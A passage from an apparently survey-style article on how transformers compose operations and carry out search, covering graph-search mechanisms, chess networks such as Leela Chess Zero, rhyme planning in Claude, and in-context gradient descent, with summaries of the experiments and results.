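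### Stored fragments and narrow heuristics

Some researchers doubt that models compose operations at all. Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of solutions they have seen in training. Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic using many narrow heuristics, each applying only to certain numbers, rather than one general algorithm. On either account, a model could often answer correctly without computing the intermediate result that composition requires.

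Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for that intermediate result in Llama 3 3B, in cases where the model answered correctly. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which words the vectors there would produce. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared.

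Both routes could lead to correct answers, and a task's accuracy was only weakly related to how often the intermediate result appeared. Whether it appeared also differed between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling the sum versus adding 100 and doubling the sum. This difference is easier to explain with heuristics than with a general procedure. Across all examples, 82% had either a strong signal of the intermediate result or almost none.

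The geometry of the word vectors was the best predictor of whether the model skipped the intermediate step. The model tended to skip it when adding one fixed vector to the representation of the question led close to the answer. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks. The logit lens detects only what the output layer can read, so failing to find the intermediate result is weak evidence by itself that the model skipped the step, but a second decoding method and interventions on the activations gave similar results.

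A direct route needn't be a stored fragment, since one shift that works for many inputs is a kind of general rule. Zhang and colleagues' network also falls between the two views. It memorized its training questions first and learned to answer new ones much later. It could then answer pairings it had never seen, which matching stored pairs can't explain. But it relied on second facts it had practiced, which shows that it hadn't learned a rule for applying any fact it knew.

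### Changes to architecture and data that help

Combining operations should be easier if the same ones are available at every step, so several designs reuse layers. The Neural Data Router, introduced by Csordás and colleagues in 2021, applies one layer repeatedly. It has a gate that lets a position keep its vector unchanged until the results it needs are ready, and a form of attention that favors the nearest match. On a standard task in which a network applies a series of lookup tables, it was tested on longer series than it had trained on and made no errors.

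Zhang and colleagues repaired their network in a similar way. They gave its top four layers the same weights as its bottom four, so it ran the same four layers twice. The second pass could then retrieve every fact that the first pass could, and the network learned to answer all four kinds of two-hop question.

Looping might also explain Astra's results. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another term for looping, and that OpenAI says it limited the amount of looping. Subramani suggests that even a little looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right without a version of Astra that lacks the loops.

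A different approach starts from the attention formula. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, point out that a layer with several heads can be read as a *hypernetwork*, a network that sets the weights of another network. If aₕ is the weight that head h gives to position j when it computes the output at position i, then position j contributes

(Σₕ aₕ · OₕVₕ) xⱼ

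The matrices OₕVₕ are the heads' OV circuits. They are the same for every pair of positions, but their mixture varies from pair to pair. On this reading, the attention weights across the heads form a short code that specifies which operation the layer applies to xⱼ, and a new mixture of familiar codes would specify a new combination of operations. In trained networks, the code predicted which subtasks the network was performing, even in combinations absent from its training data.

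That result is a correlation, so Schug and colleagues also changed the architecture. In ordinary attention, the operation the code selects is always linear. They inserted a ReLU between V and O, which allows more complex operations without adding parameters, and normalized the attention weights across heads instead of positions. The modified network generalized better to new combinations on abstract reasoning tasks. Unmodified transformers also improved on new combinations with larger models and more data.

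Learning to chain facts stored in the weights can require a prohibitive amount of training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small transformers on questions of two, three and four hops. The data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Pointer doubling, the shortcut for following long chains in a prompt, offers no obvious way to reduce these requirements, because facts in the weights have no positions at which the model could update pointers.

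## Search on graphs within a single forward pass

In a search problem, unlike a chain of references, each step offers several ways forward, and most are wrong. The standard test uses a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by edges. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names a start and a goal, and the network must give the next vertex on a path to the goal. Many reasoning problems have this form. For example, if the edges are rules such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", a path from one statement to another is a proof.

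Researchers like graphs because an ordinary program can generate any number of them and work out the right answers. They can also set the difficulty. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure it by *lookahead*, which is the number of steps from the start to the goal, or the length of the longest wrong branch if that is shorter. (A network can rule out a short branch as soon as it ends.)

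Graphs also let researchers remove shortcuts. In randomly generated graphs the lookahead is usually only 1 or 2, so a network can do well with almost no search. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a *balanced* set of graphs in which every lookahead is equally common and the wrong branches from the start are at least as long as the right path. They also added more vertices and edges so that a network couldn't infer a vertex's role from its number of edges.

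### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network without a causal mask on 883 million balanced graphs with up to 41 vertices. It reached nearly perfect accuracy at every lookahead up to 20. A network that followed one edge per layer would cover six steps, or 12 if it worked from both ends, so this one must use a faster method.

They propose that it uses *path-merging*. Each vertex stores the set of vertices that it can reach, and in each layer it adds the sets of vertices already in its own set. Take a graph with two branches from the start s:

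```
s → a → b → c → g
s → p → q → r → t
```

The goal is g, so the right answer is a. If each vertex begins with its direct successors, the sets grow like this:

| Vertex | At the start | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | a, p | a, b, p, q | a, b, c, g, p, q, r, t |
| a | b | b, c | b, c, g |
| b | c | c, g | c, g |
| c | g | g | g |
| p | q | q, r | q, r, t |
| q | r | r, t | r, t |
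| r | t | t | t |

After two merges, a's set contains g and p's set doesn't, so the network should move to a. The reach doubles with each merge, as in pointer doubling, but each vertex has to store a set instead of a single pointer because it can have several successors. The method also works backward, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it.

To find out whether the trained network does this, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation for one graph at a time:

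1. Set each attention weight at the last token of the last layer to zero, or to the largest weight in its row. If the score of the network's answer falls by more than a fixed amount, mark that weight as important.
2. Do the same in the earlier layers, and also mark any weight that affects the important ones in the last layer.
3. Replace one vertex name in the input with an unused name, or erase one position code, and check whether the match between query and key changes. This shows what information each important weight depends on.
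4. Assemble the steps from the first layer upward. Keep a step only if the information it needs had already arrived through other explained steps, and if it contributes to the answer.

A graph counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges led from every vertex on the correct path to the final output. Almost all of the 2,000 test graphs met this criterion in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

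The comparison with an untrained network shows that the method doesn't find merging in every network. But the method discards steps that don't fit the hypothesis, so the network could also be using a second procedure alongside merging, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would add a false member to a vertex's set and check whether the network takes the wrong branch.

The network also merged less efficiently than the table suggests, often combining smaller sets when larger ones were available. It had more layers than it needed, so training put little pressure on it to merge more efficiently. This may be why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

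### Climbing a tree from the goal

A network searching a tree can avoid choosing between branches by working backward from the goal, because every vertex except the root has exactly one parent. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found this method in a six-layer network with a causal mask. The network was given a binary tree of 16 vertices and had to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of unseen trees.

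The first layer copies each edge's parent to the token for its child, and copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, a *deduction head* finds the edge whose child is the current vertex and fetches the parent. It works like an induction head in reverse, returning the item before the match instead of the one after. With five layers after the first, the network can climb five edges before it outputs the next vertex.

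The main evidence comes from *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an activation with one from another input where it should carry the same information. On this account, the head in layer 4 fetches the vertex three edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same vertex in that position. Such swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still described the first four layers well, but not the last two.

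For those longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices in parallel, at tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas. The last position then joins these paths to its own. For example, if it holds a path from the goal up to B and another token holds a path from B up to A, joining them gives a path from the goal up to A. Replacing the vectors at these extra tokens had little effect on paths of up to five edges but a large effect on longer ones. This network therefore also merges paths, though only a few of them. When that isn't enough, it favors children of the current vertex that have children of their own. This heuristic makes sense because a leaf can't lead to a distant goal.

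A designer can limit a transformer to crossing one edge per layer, though attention itself doesn't impose that limit. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped transformer in which information can cross only one edge per loop. On questions about whether one vertex can reach another, the model's accuracy falls to chance when it has one loop fewer than the path has edges.

### Shortest paths by distance

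A network can also choose the next vertex by estimating distances, without tracing any path to the goal. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs with up to 10 vertices and two-way edges. They found no evidence that the transformers used Dijkstra's algorithm or similar methods.

After the first layer, the marker that follows each edge in the prompt holds a vector for that edge. The distances between these vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the same edges in a *spectral embedding*, a standard method that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix to give closely connected parts of a graph similar coordinates. In the second layer, one head attends to the edges at the current vertex and another to the edges at the target.

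From this, Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm. If eᵢ are the coordinates of the current vertex's edges and fⱼ those of the target's edges, it follows the edge

i* = argminᵢ minⱼ ‖eᵢ − fⱼ‖

and then repeats the choice from the next vertex. The algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, and the transformer in 99.42%.

The similar scores are weak evidence that the transformer and the algorithm work the same way, since any two nearly perfect methods agree on most graphs. Knowing whether they fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The comparison also favors the algorithm, because a single eigenvector was enough for only about 80% of graphs and Cohen and colleagues used more for the others.

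A prediction about vector size provides somewhat better support. A full set of coordinates needs at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges, and a graph with 10 vertices can have up to 45 edges. Networks with vectors of 64 or more dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 failed. The network with 32 succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges and failed at 35. But Cohen and colleagues didn't change the edge vectors to see whether the network would choose a different path, and they don't explain how a single layer computes something so close to eigenvectors.

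### How far a given number of layers can reach

For a related task there is an exact limit. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that must decide, for every pair of vertices in a graph with two-way edges, whether any path connects them. A graph's *diameter* is the greatest distance between two connected vertices, counted along the shortest path. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can give the right answer for every graph with a diameter of at most

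3^L

This gives 3 for one layer, 9 for two, 27 for three and 81 for four.

The reach triples because both matching and copying extend it. Suppose each vertex's vector lists every vertex within r edges of it. Two vertices match if their lists overlap, which can happen when they are up to 2r edges apart. The first vertex then copies the second's list, which reaches up to r edges further. In the path-merging example, a vertex reads only from vertices already in its own set, so the reach only doubles.

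Ye and colleagues use A for the matrix that has a 1 for every edge and for every vertex paired with itself. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when its two vertices are at most k edges apart. A layer multiplies three matrices that each contain powers of A up to r, so its result contains powers up to 3r.

They also prove that if no weight is negative, every such network with L layers fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. The simplified transformer has no causal mask and uses ReLU instead of softmax. Each layer appends its result to the residual vector instead of adding it, so the vector doubles in length with every layer. Even without the restriction on weights, trained versions behaved as the theorem predicts, and were reliable up to a distance of 9 with two layers and 27 with three. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

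### Training data that teach a shortcut

To see whether training finds this method, Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of 10 vertices. No distance in those chains exceeds 9, so two layers should have been enough.

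The networks had partly learned a shortcut based on *degree*, the number of edges at a vertex. In random graphs, two vertices with many edges are usually connected by a path. The shortcut fails badly when a graph consists of two separate groups and each vertex is joined to all the others in its group. Every vertex then has a high degree, but no path joins the two groups.

Ye and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training graphs whose paths are too long for the network to detect. If two connected vertices are 12 edges apart, a two-layer network can't detect the path, so it can improve its prediction only by relying on something like degree. Disconnected graphs discourage the shortcut, because it predicts connections that don't exist in them. In their analysis of the simplified transformer, both methods gain strength early in training, and the balance between these two kinds of graph then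 determines which method prevails.

This suggests restricting the training data to graphs within the network's limit. The same ordinary two-layer network, trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, also succeeded on the separate chains. For a simplified one-layer network, whose limit is 3, the best training data included graphs with diameters up to exactly that limit. With a maximum of 2, the network didn't learn to handle distance 3, and with a maximum of 4, it struggled to learn the general method. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

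Saparov and colleagues also found that success depended on the training data. A network trained on ordinary random graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5, which appeared in its training data, but rarely. Training on the balanced graphs fixed this, but only for small graphs. Among eight-layer networks, trained from 14 random starts for each graph size, the proportion that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't help. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, they reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it showed no clear relation to network size.

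This failure seems to come from the difficulty of finding the method during training. Limited reach can't explain it, because a graph with 31 vertices allows a lookahead of at most 15, which takes only four merges. Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models won't learn to search robustly through standard training, but their evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch. They leave open whether much larger models or a different training procedure would succeed.

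### What the training signal rewards

Experiments on star graphs, in which equally long branches spread out from the starting vertex, help explain why the method is hard to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers trained to write the path to a given endpoint did no better than guessing a branch. During training, the network sees the correct path up to each vertex it has to predict, so it can get every vertex after the first by looking up a single edge. Only its prediction of the first vertex trains it to find the right branch.

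*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) shows that small changes make the task learnable with the same kind of model. One change is to hide or replace some of the earlier path vertices during training, so that the network sometimes has to follow two or three edges, a smaller version of the full problem. The task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

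In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked only for the first vertex and trained each model on branches of a single length, so it couldn't practice on easier cases. A small transformer learned to handle branches of up to three vertices, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B up to five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. A model counted as handling a length if it beat chance for at least one of the tested numbers of branches, which is a lenient standard.

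Models trained on branches of up to five vertices also beat chance at lengths of up to eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight had failed. They could carry out a longer search than they could discover from right and wrong answers alone. From this, Xu and colleagues argue that Saparov's networks got much further because their training data mixed short and long searches, and each increase in length adds one more repetition of the same step. Models that wrote out the path backward from the goal learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

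Whenever the small transformer solved a task with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path back from the goal, but when it failed, its attention was spread evenly over the graph. Xu and colleagues describe the even spread as consistent with parallel or blind search, but a network that had learned no method would also produce it. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which can follow longer chains of lookups without writing them out.

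### Depth-first search in written steps

A network that writes out its search can try a branch and go back if it fails. In *depth-first search*, it moves to an unvisited successor of the current vertex if there is one, and otherwise returns to the vertex it came from. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a two-layer transformer that does this. Unlike the other networks described here, it spreads the search over many forward passes, one for each move, and keeps a record of the search in the text.

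The first layer copies the preceding token, so that the second vertex of each edge also carries the first, and each written step also carries the step before. The second layer has two heads:

- The *forward head* gives a high score to the successors of the current vertex and cancels the score of any vertex already visited.
- The *backtracking head* looks at every move into or out of the current vertex. A trip to a successor and back cancels out, which leaves a lower score for the vertex from which the search first arrived.

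Suppose s leads to a and p, a leads only to b, b leads nowhere, and p leads to the goal g. If the search tries a first, it continues like this:

| Written so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| s a | b | s | b |
| s a b | none | a | a |
| s a b a | none, since b is visited | s | s |
| s a b a s | p, since a is visited | none | p |
| s a b a s p | g | s | g |

One layer can't do this efficiently because it can't first attach an edge's source to its target. Ma and Sojoudi measure a network's size as the number of heads times the vector width times the numerical precision. On dense graphs with N vertices, the size of a one-layer network must grow at least as fast as N², while their two-layer network needs a size of only about N log N.

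More layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can test whether a successor leads to the goal within a total of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 33 for eight. The added layers double the reach just as path-merging does. This construction has no causal mask, and the test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest path or a faster search in the worst case.

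Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer solution, under restrictive conditions. They fix the first layer and what the second layer's two heads copy, so training only has to determine where those heads attend. All the training examples use one graph shape with its vertices renamed in every possible way, and the initial weights have a special form. The error then falls towards zero on every graph with the same number of vertices, including shapes absent from training. In simulations with 16 vertices, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

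Two related proofs concern trees. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from a goal to the root and then write that path in reverse. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the transformer isn't given the tree in advance and learns from success or failure. After training on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2, it can search deeper trees.

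Larger graphs remain difficult despite these proofs. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks to predict the next move of a depth-first search. The networks learned this task at every graph size tested, but more slowly on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but no less computation.

### Whether parallel merging is search

Saparov and colleagues call path-merging a search, while Ye and colleagues describe a similar computation as taking powers of a matrix. Ma and Sojoudi hold that a network searching a graph must choose among alternatives, remember what it has explored and backtrack when a branch fails. Path-merging doesn't meet that standard. In the worked example, the sets for p, q and r would grow in the same way if the goal were t, and the network doesn't stop when p turns out to be a dead end. It uses the goal only at the end, to check which of s's successors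 can reach it.

That standard may be too strict, because it would also exclude breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that extends all paths evenly and never backtracks. Path-merging also works on graphs the network has never seen, so it can't be retrieving a stored answer, and it compares candidates by checking a and p against the same goal. It therefore counts as run-time search in a broad sense, as an exhaustive method that tries everything at once. Climbing a tree from the goal is less clearly search, because there is never more than one parent to consider. The shortest-path network compares alternatives, but by estimated distance and without exploring where they lead.

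Exhaustive merging is practical here because the prompt lists every vertex, which gives the network somewhere to store each set. In a game such as chess, the prompt doesn't list the positions a few moves ahead, and there are far too many to store. A network that looked ahead would therefore have to generate positions itself and leave most of them out.

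## Amortised search: look-ahead, planning and written search steps

A chess engine generates positions as it needs them and abandons most of the lines it starts, which takes time at every move. An alternative is to run the engine on many positions in advance and train a network to reproduce its answers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a blog post from the AI company Conjecture, calls the first approach direct optimisation and the second amortised optimisation, because the second spreads a large initial computation over many later uses.

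Let R(x, y) be the score of answer y to problem x. A direct optimiser works out

y*(x) = argmax over y of R(x, y)

afresh for every x. An amortised one starts from D solved problems and looks for the network weights θ with the smallest total error on them:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ error(f_θ(xᵢ), y*(xᵢ))

After that, the network answers a new problem in a single forward pass. In practice, the solved examples contain whatever the slow procedure returned within its time limit, so the network approximates that procedure rather than the true optimum.

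Suppose one search costs C, one forward pass costs c, and training costs T. Over N uses, amortisation is cheaper if

N > (D·C + T) / (C − c)

The right-hand side is always larger than D, so the network has to answer more questions than it was trained on before it saves anything, though a popular model easily answers that many.

Amortised search is prone to errors on unusual inputs. A direct optimiser can spend more time on an unusual position, while an amortised one depends on how well the network generalises from its training examples. More training makes the network a better model of those examples, which doesn't help with a problem unlike any of them.

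We can't determine what a network computes just from how it was trained, because the best way to reproduce the results of a search may be to search. NicholasKees and janus point out that a short program that looks ahead could replace a whole book of chess openings, so training might favour it as the more compact solution. But looking ahead takes more computation, and a forward pass can do only a fixed amount. A network trained on a chess engine's answers might therefore recognise patterns, look ahead a few moves, or do some of each. All of these could produce the same moves, so we can't infer from strong play which one the network uses.

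### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far transformers can amortise search in chess. They had Stockfish, the strongest engine at the time, evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

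To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest predicted value. The program therefore compares candidate moves outside the forward pass, but the network's predicted value for each move has to account for everything after it.

The table shows results from a tournament between the programs and from 10,000 puzzles. To solve a puzzle, a program had to find the whole winning sequence. Elo is the standard rating of playing strength.

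| Player | Searches during play | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

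The transformer reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. The version of Stockfish it learned from is still much stronger. The gap is 412 points, so by the usual Elo formula the network would score between eight and nine points in 100 games against it. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

Memorisation can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Pattern recognition and internal look-ahead both remain possible, and the effect of depth fits either explanation. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of a set of puzzles, and one with 8 layers solved 80%. Going to 16 or 32 layers made little difference. A look-ahead could use successive layers to go further, but recognising complicated patterns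 also takes several layers.

Some of the network's mistakes came from its training targets. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the researchers converted all such reports to a 100% chance of winning. The targets therefore didn't favour a mate in three over a mate in five, and the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In online play, when the top five moves all looked completely winning, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, so the online ratings benefited slightly from search.

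### Signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising lines and updates its estimates. The part of the network that chooses moves learns to predict the share of search visits each move receives. If a search spends 80 of its 100 visits on one move, the training target for that move is 80%. Because it is trained on search results, this network is also amortised, and it can play from a single forward pass.

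In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside a chess-playing transformer. The network has 15 layers and no causal mask, and each of the 64 squares has its own position, like a token in a text. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then checkmates on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

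If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. To test this, researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they copied the vector at one square from the altered board into the run on the original board.

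At layer 10, this intervention at the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting the head's attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting its 4,095 other weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the paths of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant ones from reading the third move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. This suggests that the network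 uses these heads to work out what the moved piece would do there. A probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

This is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. It is weaker evidence that Leela simulates the game, because a network that had stored a pattern for this kind of knight sacrifice would also have to check h4. Choosing puzzles that a weaker network fails to solve rules out simple patterns but not subtle ones. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time, so they claim look-ahead but not search.

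### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The fifth move's square had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. The signal for the seventh move was weak, though a probe still did better on Leela than on an untrained network.

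The head in layer 12 responds to particular patterns of squares, such as a capture on the square just moved to, followed by a move elsewhere. It seems to respond the same way whether the pattern covers moves one to three or three to five. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism. It also means a single layer can bring back information from several future moves, so the network need not play through the line one move at a time.

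The results for the opponent's replies raise more doubt about simulation. Probes could find these replies, the second and fourth moves, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved to those squares. A tree search depends heavily on the opponent's options. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may simply be obvious in most of these puzzles, where sacrifices that force a capture are common.

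Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it divided its probability about equally between two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so later moves in one line affect whether the network chooses the other. This is the closest these experiments come to showing search, but the puzzles had only two short lines each, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

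Changing the rules might help show whether a network searches at run time. Cruz proposes testing such networks on slightly modified chess. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to take its goal as an input, so that a new goal leads to new solutions without retraining. If a network adapted to new rules or a new goal in this way, that would be strong evidence of run-time search. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because a network could have a real look-ahead procedure with the ordinary rules of chess built into it.

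### Right moves that later layers discard

The network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see the top-ranked move at each layer. The ranking of moves in the middle layers is almost unrelated to the final ranking, and many right moves appear in a middle layer and are then displaced by others. This differs from how NicholasKees and janus had interpreted logit lens results from language models, which they took to mean that transformers find candidate solutions early and then refine them.

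The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles that the network had solved at some layer but got wrong in the end. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these *forgotten puzzles* and found much the same pattern as on 23,601 solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices or other forcing moves, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. They calculated a direction in the residual stream that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and added it at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

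Part of this gain may not come from recovering an answer the network had already computed. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward attacking moves, so any push towards attack should help, whether or not the network had already found the solution. The experiment does show that a preference for safety contributes to the errors.

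Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. So the training target was fine, but the network failed to reproduce it, probably because such positions are very rare in its training games. Amortisation is expected to cause this kind of error on unusual inputs. A small amount of search would fix most of these errors. When the researchers gave the network the positions after the right move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the first higher in 97% of cases.

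### Planned rhymes

A language model may select a word well before writing it. According to Jenner and colleagues, Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that upcoming tokens can be partly decoded from a model's earlier vectors, but didn't focus on whether that information affects what the model writes next.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a rhyming second line that ended with "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

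The researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although this doesn't rhyme. The earlier words in the line changed as well as the last one, so the model was writing towards the planned word. These results also show that the early signal influenced the second line and wasn't just a by-product of reading "grab it".

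The presence of two candidates at once looks a little like search, though the experiment doesn't show the model drafting a line for each and comparing the results. The model could have learned from many poems which words rhyme with "grab it" and which of those are associated with carrots. In that case the choice of word is amortised, and the model uses its later forward passes to write a line that fits the word.

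Later in 2025, Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised its rhymes on the same task instead of planning them. On programming tasks, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. Planning may therefore depend on the model's size, its training or the prompt, and one couplet isn't enough to distinguish these factors.

### Learning inside the forward pass

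Another kind of run-time optimisation improves a single candidate instead of comparing several. Suppose a prompt contains n pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a new x, and the network must predict the matching y. One approach is to fit a rule y = w·x to the pairs by gradient descent, the method that also trains the network itself. Starting from w = 0, with a squared-error loss and a step size η, one step gives

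w = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for the new x is

w·x = (η/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x) yᵢ

This is linear attention, with the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and x as the query. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × (3·2 + 6·4) = 6, which is correct for the rule y = 2x.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that carry out a step of gradient descent, and found that small networks trained on regression problems behaved very similarly. More layers can carry out more steps. The network learns the procedure during training but does the fitting while it reads the prompt, so it isn't just retrieving a stored answer. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* treats results of this kind as a possible early case of a direct optimiser inside an amortised network.

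There are good reasons to doubt that large language models learn from examples in this way. The exact match with gradient descent requires attention without softmax, and the networks were trained only on regression problems. Gradient descent on all the examples together also gives the same result regardless of their order, whereas reordering the examples often changes a language model's answer, as Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2023. For everyday few-shot tasks, the evidence for function vectors suggests a simpler account, in which the examples select an operation the model already has. A model could do both, but so far interventions in large models support only the selection of operations.

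### Search written as text

A model can also learn to write out its search. It is trained on traces that record each step of a search algorithm, including the dead ends. A popular choice of algorithm is A*, which always explores next from the location with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. As with the written depth-first search in the previous section, the model has to work out only one step at a time. Training still amortises the rule for choosing each step, but the search itself takes place in the output and gets longer when the problem is harder.

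Models trained on A* traces usually receive the whole maze or puzzle at the start. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, studied a harder case, in which the model discovers the search space as it goes. At each step it chooses one state in a hidden tree. It then learns that state's children and gets a noisy estimate of the state's value, defined as the average reward from walking at random from there to the end of a branch. The next choice can be any state that it has seen but not visited:

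available states = all children revealed so far − all states visited

Only a few branches end in a reward. A greedy strategy always picks a child of whichever visited state has the best estimate, while Monte Carlo tree search also uses some steps to try little-explored branches.

Kim and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can exactly reproduce the choices of several such strategies, but its width has to grow in proportion to the number of steps and the number of children per state. The proof uses hard attention and allows an arbitrary function at each token. In experiments, ordinary transformers trained from scratch learned to imitate the strategies and showed some ability to continue for more steps or search deeper trees than in training.

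Without special training, the language model Qwen3-8B found the best reward about as often as a strategy that picked states at random. The test used binary trees of depth 6, with 126 states below the root and rewards at eight of them. The model did even worse with its reasoning mode switched on. Fine-tuning it on search traces improved its results and reduced the gap to the specialised algorithms. These results come from one fairly small model, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

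The set-up also tests only part of problem-solving. The environment supplies the possible next steps and rates them, so the model only has to learn where to look next. A model working on a proof must also come up with the steps and judge how promising they are.

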